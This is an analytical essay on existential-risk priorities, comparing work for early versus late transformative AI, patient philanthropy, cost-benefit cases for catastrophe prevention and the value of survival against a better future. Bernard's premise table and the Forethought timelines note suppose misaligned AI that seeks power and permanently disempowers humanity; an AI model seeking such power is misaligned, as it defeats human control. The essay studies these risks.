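| Ratio, as estimated in 2015 | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
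| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, late to early | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. An extra year of work on early AI therefore looked about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought early AI much less likely.

The second model assumes that work attracts more work. If the total grows exponentially, raising it by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so an extra year of work achieves more on the problem that people have worked on less. The value ratio becomes the probability ratio times the ratio of work already done, 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late AI is worth about one and a half times as much as work on early AI.

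Cotton-Barratt made the two models err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that people working on late AI should concentrate on attracting others. The inputs are too uncertain for a more precise conclusion, since the first model gives a ratio of 0.12 when its lowest estimates are combined and 153 when its highest are.

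He also saw a reason to expect too little work on the possibility that AI comes soon. If the chance of that is 1%, anyone who prepares for it has a 99% chance of looking foolish afterwards, and few people want to spend twenty years on something that will probably seem like a waste of time.

### Forecasts in 2026

Cotton-Barratt's period for early AI ends in nine years, and AI now looks much more likely to arrive within it than it did in 2015. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He defines this loosely as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but he gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

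Other forecasters disagree about the date, but most are also very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for predicting early arrival, thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at almost every mental task, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range extends from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Some of the gap between the two medians comes from defining the milestone differently.

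Forecasts can also change quickly. Over five years, the average AGI forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five years away. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video on why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, they were shifting back towards earlier dates.

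Ord's forecast, which implies a 20% to 50% chance of transformative AI by 2035, changes Cotton-Barratt's calculation. Suppose the chance is 40%, with another 40% for the following fifty years. The probability ratio is then 1 instead of 0.22. If nothing else had changed, early work would be worth 15 times as much as late work in the first model and three times as much in the second.

But Ord thinks the professionals who work on making AI go well already hedge strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it. If they have now done three times as much work on early AI as on late AI, the second model gives a ratio of 0.33, which favours late AI more than its 2015 result did. So the rise in probability does not settle whether an extra researcher should work on early or late AI.

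### Projects that take years to pay off

Ord concludes from his forecast that governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival, because the world will be least ready then. He also thinks people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or building an organisation. In 2009 he and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and he believes it has achieved thousands of times what he could have done alone.

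He gives the example of writing another book, which he had once thought would take too long. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first. That chance lowers the book's expected value by only a fifth, so writing it is still a good choice if it was clearly the best option before accounting for the risk.

His calculation treats early and late arrival as equally important. To see what happens if they are not, suppose there is a probability p that AI arrives before a slow project matures, in which case the project is useless. A quick project helps whenever AI arrives, but it achieves m times as much if AI comes early. If AI comes late, the slow project achieves k times as much as the quick one. The slow project is better when

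(1 − p)k > pm + (1 − p), or k > 1 + pm/(1 − p).

| How much more quick work achieves if AI comes early (m) | Slow project must achieve, if p is 20% | Slow project must achieve, if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.25 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 3 times as much | 1.75 times as much | 4 times as much |
| 9 times as much | 3.25 times as much | 10 times as much |

Ord expects that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time once they allow for AI's arrival. That is plausible in the top rows, since a person's best option is often several times as good as the next. It is much less plausible if early arrival is both likely and unusually easy to influence.

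If AI arrives late, the world will also have changed. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters think of AI. Work that depends on today's leaders and politics could then lose most of its value. He also advises people not to say things that would discredit them if AI takes a long time.

### The case for concentrating on early arrival

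People who want to concentrate on early arrival argue that their work would make a larger difference in that case. A post on the blog Multiplier gives two reasons. Early arrival is more neglected, because governments and other institutions will have had less time to take the problem seriously. It is also easier to prepare for, because we can already guess which companies, countries and techniques will be involved.

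The post weights each period by how important its decisions about AI will be and by how much a person could influence them. Its starting figures, endorsed by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% between 2029 and 2032, 20% between 2033 and 2036, and 40% after that. To account for influence, it then multiplies the first share by three and divides the last by three. Rescaled to total 100%, the shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

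These weights would change a student's choice. The post considers a master's degree that takes up all of 2027 and 2028 and makes the student 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Without the adjustment for influence, she gives up 15% of the total importance and gains 40% of the next 45%, which is 18%, so the degree is worth taking. With the adjustment, she gives up 44% and gains about 17%. Work before 2029 only has to be more than 1.2 times as effective, rather than three times, for the degree to be a mistake. The author concedes that the weights are crude and may be completely wrong, but they would have to be wrong by a lot to make the degree worth taking.

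The argument is weaker for people who cannot contribute straight away. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by two researchers, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. The value of reducing the risk of AI takeover is the size of the reduction multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The note estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth about 30% to 50% more if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027, mainly because a few people would be less likely to seize power. Work aimed at the 2027 case would therefore have to reduce the risk by 30% to 50% more than work aimed at the 2035 case to be equally valuable.

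The researchers think experienced people who can start now may well meet that condition, but donors probably don't. If AI research is automated by 2027, few projects could grow fast enough to absorb large sums. By 2035 there would also be more people and money. The effective altruism community, which provides much of both, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large. The researchers warn that they might have reached a different ranking with a slightly different model, or on a different day.

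Ord has kept to his position since March. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, he still gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, though he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He accepted that preparing for early arrival is more neglected and easier to make concrete, but rejected blanket advice to choose only projects that produce results within a year or two. He would rather people specialise, with some preparing for arrival next year and others for arrival in the 2040s. A town near a volcano that might erupt in one year or in ten needs an evacuation plan, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava.

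Another reason to postpone some research is that later AI systems may be able to do it faster and better. *Which questions can't we punt?* considers which strategic questions people could leave to such systems. The post suggests that anyone working on a question now in case that help doesn't arrive should think specifically about a world without it. That world would probably be worse in other ways too, so the most useful work there might differ from what seems most useful today.

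### Spending now or investing

A donor who invests money now can give far more later. MacAskill calculates that at a return of 5% a year after inflation, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the world economy grows one percentage point more slowly, the sum's share of the economy would still be seven times what it is today. Later donors may also know more. Someone with a 60% chance of choosing the right project should be willing to hand the money to someone with an 80% chance.

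The obvious objection is that humanity may not survive to use the savings. Economists treat this as a discount, because each year of saving carries some risk that the money will never do any good. If h is the yearly chance of extinction and i is the return, a dollar saved for t years has an expected worth of

(1 + i)^t × (1 − h)^t.

With an annual return of 5% and an extinction risk of 20% per century, saving money for 200 years still multiplies its expected value by about 11,000. The chance of extinction would have to be about 4.8% a year, or more than 99% per century, to cancel the return. Even people who are very pessimistic about extinction therefore cannot reject saving because of that risk alone.

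The economist Philip Trammell developed the case for what he calls patient philanthropy. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) interviewed him about it in *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*. Trammell thinks higher returns and better knowledge outweigh the risk that a fund loses its money or that later trustees abandon its values.

In a paper on how donors should discount the future, he also points out that a patient donor has to consider what other funders will do. Suppose a foundation that cares equally about every generation and a government that cares mainly about its present voters both pay for pandemic prevention. The government spends most of its budget early. If each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, the foundation's money will do little good while the government is spending heavily, but much more once the government has stopped. Trammell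 (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that in the simplest cases patient funders spend nothing at first and impatient ones spend nothing later. Impatient funders also benefit from moving first.

This argument is weaker for dangers that impatient funders neglect. If governments spend very little on a threat today, the best opportunities are still open, and a patient donor doesn't need to wait for others to finish spending. The argument also requires investments to grow faster than the cost of reducing risk, and nobody knows how fast that cost grows. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that there is no simple model of how it changes over time.

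In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) challenges the idea using the example of cash gifts. A donor could give $10 billion to poor people now and let them invest it at 7% a year. After a century they or their heirs would have about $8.7 trillion, so a foundation isn't the only way to get the benefit of compound growth. But recipients can't invest a reduction in extinction risk in the same way, because it keeps them alive without giving them more money to reduce the risk again.

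### Whether now is the most influential time

Saving would be a mistake if money could do far more good now than it ever will again, but MacAskill doubts this. His first argument is that, before looking at any evidence, people should assume they were drawn at random from everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, each person's chance of being among the million most influential is only one in a million trillion.

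Raising this probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill says that for a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance, this ratio is about three. The evidence for a time of perils consists mostly of informal arguments, and people have often exaggerated the importance of their own time. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si told the king of Qin that his opportunity to unify the country was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

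Mogensen replies that MacAskill's starting probability is so tiny only because he assumes that humanity will survive. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, the right starting probability is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, which may be very different from 1 divided by the average N. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive today are the last, that alone makes the starting probability at least 1 in 77,000, more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

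Counting centuries instead of people gives a much higher starting probability. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for three centuries, and that humanity then lasts another million centuries if it survives. The expected number of remaining centuries is about 512,000. But there is a 20% chance that this century is the last, a 16% chance that the next one is, and a 12.8% chance that the third is. Averaging 1/N, where N is now the number of centuries, gives a 32% chance that the present century is the most influential of those remaining. Most of this probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out, the futures that people who work on existential risk hope to prevent.

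MacAskill's second argument is that influence has grown over time. A well-educated European in 1600 knew nothing of asteroid impacts or supervolcanoes and held moral views that most people now reject. That person would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it on improving the distant future. MacAskill thinks the same is true of donors in 1920 and even 1970, so we should expect our successors to be better able to improve the future than we are.

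Mogensen objects that MacAskill's argument depends on an unclear distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as spending, though both may pay off in the distant future. Investment may also have become more effective over time. If spending and investing have always been equally good, donors have no reason to save just because spending achieves more now than it did in 1600. They need to know how the gap between the two has changed, which MacAskill's comparison with 1600 does not show.

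Mogensen's reply therefore weakens the argument that we cannot be living at a special time, but it doesn't show that donors should spend now. MacAskill notes that donors should save whether the most influential time is a century or a thousand years away. The world may be as dangerous in two centuries as it is today, and by then a fund could be thousands of times as large. If the danger will last a few centuries, as proponents of the time of perils hypothesis usually say, that alone is a reason to save.

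### How the length of the danger affects saving

If people knew when the danger would end, even the small discount for extinction would largely disappear. Money set aside for the last dangerous century is useless if humanity dies out first. But if humanity reaches that century, no other dangerous centuries remain, so making that one safer is worth more. In Thorstad's formula these effects cancel exactly. Removing a fraction f of the risk in any one of the N dangerous centuries raises the chance of reaching safety by the same amount, f·r(1 − r)^(N−1).

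But nobody knows when the danger will end, and the main drawback of saving is that the danger may end before anyone spends the money. The table assumes that the danger has the same chance of ending each year. It shows how long the danger must last, on average, for a small donor to do better by saving for another year. The return in each column is how much faster investments grow than the cost of reducing risk.

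| Other risks to the savings | Return of 5% | Return of 2% | Return of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk of 1% per century | 21 years | 51 years | 102 years |
| Extinction risk of 20% per century | 22 years | 57 years | 130 years |
| Extinction risk of 20% per century, and a 1% chance each year that the fund fails | 28 years | 133 years | Saving never pays |

At a return of 5%, raising the extinction risk from 1% to 20% per century makes little difference to whether a donor should spend now or save. The expected length of the danger matters much more. A donor who expects it to last ten years should spend now in every case shown, while one who expects it to last three centuries should save in all but one.

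The table applies to donors too small to affect what the next dollar achieves. A large foundation, or all donors together, would face diminishing returns and should spread their spending over time. If results rise with the logarithm of spending, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, the best share of the fund to spend each year is roughly the yearly chance that the danger ends or humanity dies out. With an extinction risk of 20% per century, that is about 20% of the fund if the danger will last five years on average, 5% if it will last twenty, and 1.2% if it will last a century. The rate of return doesn't change these shares, because a higher return leaves more money to spend later but each dollar then achieves proportionally less.

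On Ord's forecast, the choice between spending now and saving can be close. Suppose a donor's money is useful only until transformative AI arrives, and earns 5% a year until then. Ignoring other risks, a dollar invested now has an expected value of $1.02 after five years and $0.90 by 2038. After a century its expected value is about $13, because it would have grown 131-fold and there is a one in ten chance that transformative AI still hasn't arrived. Saving for a decade or so therefore gains nothing on average, while saving for a century makes sense only if the donor is willing to rely on an unlikely outcome. On Greenblatt's forecast of an even chance that AI research is fully automated by March 2031, a dollar saved until then would have an expected value of only about 62 cents.

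But money may keep some of its value after that point. Greenblatt himself expects people to make many of the most important decisions about AI after 2036. Forethought adds that if AI improves gradually, donors may for a time be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers that are about as capable as people and still under human control. Unlike human staff, these researchers would need no training, and donors could add as many as they could afford. A donor who expects such a period has a reason to hold some money back even if AI is only a few years away.

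## Weighing risk reduction against present needs and a better later future

Money spent on reducing existential risk could instead buy medicine for people who are ill now, or help improve the future if humanity survives. The longer the danger lasts, the worse risk reduction compares with buying medicine. How risk reduction compares with improving the future depends mostly on whether the improvements would last.

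### Lives saved in this generation

Reducing risk and helping the living overlap, because a catastrophe would kill people who are alive now. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that those deaths alone justify far more spending on prevention. They use the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and full-scale nuclear war (5%), they get a risk of 17% over the next hundred years, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. At that rate, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

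Their proposals include monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, developing vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses, taking US missiles off hair-trigger alert and funding research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value this reduction in three steps:

- An American's chance of dying in a global catastrophe, if one happens, is at least 5/9. With 330 million Americans, the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
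- The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for saving a life is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the package passes the test even if we give future generations no weight.

Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is more realistic, and the package would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points. They admit that the years of greatest risk from AI and pandemics may come after the next decade.

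How long the danger lasts hardly affects this argument. People saved in 2035 would still face later dangers, but even a permanent risk of 20% per century would shorten a remaining life of 40 years by only about 4% in expectation. Someone who expects fifty centuries of danger therefore has almost as much reason to support the package as someone who expects two.

A donor may still find better uses for the money. A reduction of 0.1 points saves an expected 5 million lives worldwide. At 40 years each, that is 200 million years of life for $400 billion, or $2,000 per year of life. The cost falls to $400 if the reduction is 0.5 points, but the best global health charities manage about $100. A government that already pays millions of dollars to save one citizen should fund the package, while a donor who cares only about people alive today should probably give to a health charity. (Some measures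 in the package would do better than the average, and most would also prevent smaller disasters.)

### What later generations add

For a donor who also cares about later generations, the value of the package depends on how long the danger will last. Suppose half of the 0.1-point reduction is in existential risk. At $100 per year of life, $400 billion of health spending would buy 4 billion years, or about 0.6% of v, the value of one century. The table gives the package's value to later generations as a multiple of the value of that health spending. It is calculated with a risk of 20% per century until the danger ends, and makes no allowance for the fact that $400 billion would use up the cheapest health programmes.

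| Length of the danger | Later risk of 0.1% per century | Later risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 68 | 6.9 |
| 5 centuries | 35 | 3.7 |
| 10 centuries | 12 | 1.5 |
| 20 centuries | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| No end | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the later risk is 0.1%, the package beats health spending unless the danger lasts more than about 23 centuries. With Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of 0.5 points, every figure is five times as high, and the package beats health spending even if the danger never ends and the gain cannot exceed v. For someone who expects the danger to last a very long time, the choice therefore depends on how much risk a dollar removes.

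Shulman and Thornley think even people who care most about the far future should ask governments for no more than cost-benefit analysis supports. Voters would reject the sacrifices a stricter policy would demand, and the extra spending would achieve little because the best measures would already have funding. One measure can also reduce the benefit of another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. If safer laboratories halve the first chance, the total risk falls by 0.5 percentage points. If early detection then halves the second, the total risk falls by only another 0.25 percentage points.

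Some projects, such as refuges where survivors could wait out a disaster and rebuild, would do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend on these projects whatever citizens are willing to pay out of concern for others. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the annual budget would be $1.65 billion. They expect this willingness to grow if people hear the arguments. In one survey they cite, the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when the question drew attention to long-term consequences.

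They conclude that their policy would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as the stricter one. Even if that is true, the small difference in risk could make a large difference in value. If the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, removing another hundredth of a percentage point would be worth about 54 billion years of healthy life, while the whole package saves 200 million years in this generation on the cautious estimate. The case for stopping at cost-benefit analysis therefore rests mainly on what voters will accept and on respect for their preferences.

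### What it takes to put existential risk first

Some people make the stronger claim that reducing existential risk is worth overwhelmingly more than anything else. David Bernard examInes the most common version of this claim in *Charting the Precipice*, a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities. In this version, misaligned AI is the main danger, aligned AI ends the danger, and an enormous, happy future follows. Bernard breaks the case into four claims and 18 premises.

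| Claim | Number of premises | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high now, and people can reduce it | 6 | Companies can build AI that plans and acts strategically, and have strong reasons to use it. Aligning it is hard, so some of it seeks power and permanently disempowers humanity. Other dangers are serious but don't kill everyone first. |
| Aligned AI makes the risk very low and keeps it low | 5 | It can handle the other dangers and any misaligned AI. It stays aligned indefinitely, bad actors never control it, and no unforeseen danger defeats it. |
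| The future will be long, large and good | 5 | AI produces great value, human lives are good, and the lives of animals and digital minds are not too bad. Humanity does not meet aliens. |
| Morality gives this future overwhelming weight | 2 | The value of separate lives adds up, and people do not heavily discount future lives. |

Bernard doesn't estimate how likely these premises are, but he illustrates how quickly doubts accumulate. If all 18 are necessary and independent, and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 1 in 260,000. At 75% each, it is 0.56%. At 25% each, it is about 1 in 70 billion (the report prints a figure a hundred times too high). For the whole case to have a 10% chance, each premise would need to be about 88% likely.

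He warns readers not to take these figures literally, because dividing any claim into enough parts can make it look improbable. Some premises also make one another more likely. For instance, an AI that could prevent pandemics and nuclear war could probably stop a misaligned rival AI too. Not all 18 premises are necessary either, since digital minds matter only for the very largest futures.

There is also a risk of counting the same doubt twice. The first five premises come from a report by Joseph Carlsmith, who, according to Shulman and Thornley, puts the existential risk from such AI above 10% by 2070, whereas five independent premises at 50% each would give only 3%. More importantly, anyone who calculates the value of an action from the present risk, r, has already allowed for the possibility that AI is harmless, so only the other thirteen premises should reduce the result further. At 75%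 each, those thirteen have a 2.4% chance of all being true.

Bernard concludes that it is reasonable to give the whole case a low probability. Someone who puts existential risk first for this reason alone must be willing to act on probabilities below 1%. He thinks that if we consider only the next few generations, work on existential risk may be about as cost-effective as work on global health or farmed animal welfare. The cost comparison above supports a similar conclusion if the danger lasts a long time.

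How the case weakens depends on which claim is false. If aligned AI can't keep the risk low, preventing a catastrophe still saves the people alive today and perhaps a few later generations. If the future is bad, preventing extinction could do harm. Bernard's examples include people taking factory farming to other planets and an AI creating unhappy digital slaves because they are useful to its owners.

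The longer the danger lasts, the harder some of the premises are to satisfy. One is that other dangers won't destroy humanity before it has aligned AI. At the 0.08% annual risk from causes other than AI that Clancy derived from Ord, humanity has a 96% chance of surviving those causes for 50 years and a 67% chance of surviving them for five centuries. The length of the danger also matters to anyone who discounts future lives by a fixed percentage each year. At 1% a year, a life two centuries from now counts for 13% of a present one, and a life ten centuries from now for about 1 in 23,000. Bernard points out that counting every future life as 1% of a present one, however distant, would weaken the case much less.

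### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Derek Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. He thought the last 1% made the greatest difference, since survivors could rebuild and have descendants for an extremely long time. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) ask whether the population really would recover.

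Alexandrie and Eden's main tool is the *long-term value ratio*, which is the percentage of all present and future lives that a catastrophe prevents or ends, divided by the percentage of present lives that it ends. For extinction, both percentages are 100, so the ratio is 1. If half of all people die and the population stays at that level forever, the ratio is also 1. If the population soon recovers, the ratio is close to zero. Alexandrie and Eden assume that short-sighted governments spread their spending so that an extra dollar would do present people the same amount of good whichever danger it addressed. A donor who cares equally about all generations should then favour the dangers with the highest ratio.

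Whether extinction is uniquely bad depends on how survivors of a smaller catastrophe would decide how many children to have. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. If half of all people die, each survivor has twice as much land, becomes richer and can afford more children, so the population grows back to its old limit. Extinction is then uniquely bad because the population can't recover from it. If social norms determine family size instead, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the loss from the smaller catastrophe is also permanent.

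In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use to study modern birth rates, a shortage of workers raises wages, and this has two opposing effects. Children become easier to afford, but parents lose more pay when they take time off work to look after them. With standard input values, Alexandrie and Eden find that the population partly recovers if fewer than 13% of people die, but shrinks further if more do. The ratio is highest when about 35% die, so preventing a disaster of that size could do more good per dollar than preventing extinction. They say the result is too uncertain to show more than that this is possible.

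The effects of a catastrophe also depend on what else it destroys. If a war kills half of all people and destroys half of the factories, houses and machines, each surviving worker has as much capital as before. Wages stay the same, and people in the model have no reason to change their family size, so the population remains at half its old level. A pandemic that killed as many people would leave that capital intact and could have different effects.

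The same logic applies to gains. Alexandrie and Eden imagine distributing malaria nets, which save a life for about $5,000, and adding $40,000 of capital for each person saved. The extra people and their descendants would then make the population permanently larger. Assuming an estimate of 10^24 future lives, every $100 would add about 275 billion lives, roughly a thousand times the 200 million they cite from Greaves and MacAskill for biosecurity.

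This striking result depends on birth rates following the same model for the whole of humanity's future. That assumption fits badly with a future of 10^24 people, who would probably have run up against limits on land or energy. The Malthusian model would then apply, and an extra family today would make no difference to the eventual population. Alexandrie and Eden accept that such futures may matter most, even if they are unlikely, because they contain the most people. (They could still reply that the advantage would survive a good deal of doubt. If the model had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding for that long, nets with capital would still be about as good as biosecurity in expectation. People who rely on a small chance of lasting safety can't easily reject this reasoning.)

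The other important assumption is that governments have already spread their money sensibly. If they neglect extinction more than smaller disasters, cheap ways of preventing it will remain, and a donor can do more by funding those than the ratio suggests. Shulman and Thornley's evidence suggests that governments neglect catastrophes in general, but it is unclear whether they neglect extinction more than smaller disasters.

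Alexandrie and Eden add that their challenge is stronger if the risk of extinction stays high. Suppose a catastrophe halves the population for three centuries, after which it recovers. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, those three centuries contain only 0.3% of humanity's expected value, so the ratio is 0.003. If the 20% risk lasts ten centuries, the ratio is 0.018. If it never ends, the ratio is 0.49, because humanity will probably not last much longer than the recovery takes. The difference between extinction and other catastrophes is therefore greatest when the period of high risk is short.

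### Impatience in the face of extinction

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that believing extinction is likely makes people more impatient, and therefore less willing to invest in preventing it.

In their model, M is the chance of human extinction in each period, and m is the chance that any given person dies from another cause. Someone who cares only about herself multiplies the value of consumption t periods from now by (1 − M)^t × (1 − m)^t, her chance of living to enjoy it. If she cares about her descendants as much as herself, and births in her family balance deaths, she multiplies by only (1 − M)^t, because new family members replace those who die from other causes. She still discounts the future for the risk of extinction, which would kill her descendants too.

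This effect is small at the levels of risk most writers discuss. A risk of 20% per century adds about 0.22 percentage points to the yearly discount rate. Growiec and Prettner report that macroeconomic models typically use a rate of about 5%, and that people's average rate in experiments is near 33%. At 5%, a dollar in 30 years is worth 23 cents today, and adding the 20% extinction risk lowers this to 22 cents. For someone who expected a 10% risk every decade, it would fall to 17 cents. Adding the 20% per century risk would also lower the value of Shulman and Thornley's package from $646 billion to about $633 billion.

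The model doesn't include spending on prevention, so it doesn't by itself show that greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent it. For a family of constant size and consumption, M plays the same role as r in the constant-risk model, where removing a given share of the immediate risk is worth the same at any level of risk. The paradox therefore applies only to lasting protection and to actions that reduce risk by a fixed number of percentage points. If the danger eventually ends, removing a given share of the risk can even be more valuable when the risk is higher.

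The paradox holds as a claim about value mainly when the danger lasts a long time. It could be true as a claim about behaviour even when prevention is extremely valuable, since frightened people may give up on the future without doing the calculation. Growiec and Prettner offer no data on whether people do this. Discounting by 1 − M reflects only the chance that nobody will be there to benefit, and doesn't imply that future people matter less.

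Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe would work. People would then expect a lower risk once such a measure was in place, become more patient and have more reason to support it. Campaigners who persuade the public that the danger is great may therefore achieve little unless they also show that something can reduce it.

### Survival and the quality of the future

Preventing extinction does more good if the future it saves is a good one. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes Surviving, which means avoiding catastrophe in the near term, from Flourishing, which means improving the future if people survive. He argues the two deserve roughly equal priority.

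Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the expected value of the future as S × F. S is the chance that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly all the value of its future. F is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the best future people could feasibly reach. MacAskill puts S above 80% and F below 10%. If S is 80% and F is 10%, removing all the risk this century would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Raising F to 100% would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing all the risk.

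The comparison depends on F, the share of the best feasible value that the future can be expected to achieve if humanity survives. Ord writes, in a passage quoted in the Rethink Priorities report, that humanity has "a very high chance" of fulfilling its potential if it keeps that potential for long enough. If this means an F of 90%, and the risk is Ord's one in six, removing the risk would add 15% of the best feasible value and perfecting the future only 8%. MacAskill expects F to be much lower because he thinks the best futures are a narrow target that later generations are unlikely to aim for. F could be low even if the future is far better than the present.

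In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a participant argues that future people will be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. F would then be zero, so raising S would add no value, but raising F still would. Moorhouse, who wrote parts of the series with MacAskill, replies that the two of them left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they do not think such futures are very unlikely.

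Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Forethought counts humanity as surviving unless the future is worth less than about a thousandth of the best feasible one. But an event that permanently limited the future to a tenth of its potential value would be an existential catastrophe in the usual sense, so preventing it would count as reducing existential risk.

Forethought gives another reason to value survival less than its scale suggests. Worlds that need rescuing are probably badly run. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and an existential risk of 2%, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a risk of 38%. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and the future they saved has an expected F of only 1.9%. Such a world might also stay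 dangerous for longer, which would make saving it even less valuable.

Forethought estimates that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as Surviving, because nearly everyone wants to avoid death but few people think about how to use resources outside the solar system. Flourishing may also be much harder to make progress on. One company can stockpile protective equipment, while rules for settling space or for the rights of digital minds need agreement between governments. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view. But if Flourishing is 36 times as great in scale and ten times as neglected, the low end of the estimate, work on it would have to be 360 times less tractable before Surviving became the better choice. Forethought also argues that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of about 100, so MacAskill's claim of only a rough tie seems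 very cautious, unless he doubts some of the inputs.

S × F does not include how long the danger lasts. Forethought assumes that nobody today can affect humanity's chance of surviving later centuries, so a long period of danger reduces the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion. The reduction is equal only if an improvement in the future's quality is permanent. The table compares removing a tenth of this century's risk with making every later century 10% more valuable, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the danger and 0.1% afterwards. In the last column, the improvement has a 10% chance each century of being permanently undone.

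| Length of the danger | Removing a tenth of this century's risk | Permanent 10% improvement | Improvement that may be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16v | 64v | 0.6v |
| 5 centuries | 8.3v | 33v | 0.4v |
| 10 centuries | 2.8v | 11v | 0.3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 0.3v |
| No end | 0.1v | 0.4v | 0.3v |

A permanent improvement is worth four times as much as the risk reduction, however long the danger lasts. (If this century's risk were 1%, it would be worth 99 times as much.) An improvement that may be undone is worth far less than the risk reduction if the danger is short, because it would probably be lost early in the long safe era. But it is worth more than the risk reduction if the danger never ends, because humanity probably wouldn't survive long after losing it. MacAskill's case therefore relies on path-dependence, the possibility that choices made soon will become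 very hard to reverse.

The natural reply to MacAskill, that a future must exist before anyone can improve it, is stronger as a point about timing than as a point about the product S × F. The product does not by itself favour survival, because a future with no value is no better than no future. But if humanity survives, later generations can work on Flourishing and will probably know more about it, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. MacAskill also accepts that special duties to people alive today generally favour work on survival.

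But improving the future can wait only if it will still be possible later. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become fixed in the coming century. Maxipok is Bostrom's principle that people who want to improve the long-term future should concentrate on reducing existential risk. The full paper, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), concedes that maxipok would be right if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. In the EA Forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, one commenter defends the principle as a useful rule of thumb even if its strictest form is false.

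If institutions become permanent before the danger ends, people will have to work on survival and the quality of the future at the same time. Forethought warns that there may be too little time for this, since research on AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop. It thinks work on the more neglected parts of Flourishing looks comparatively better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away.
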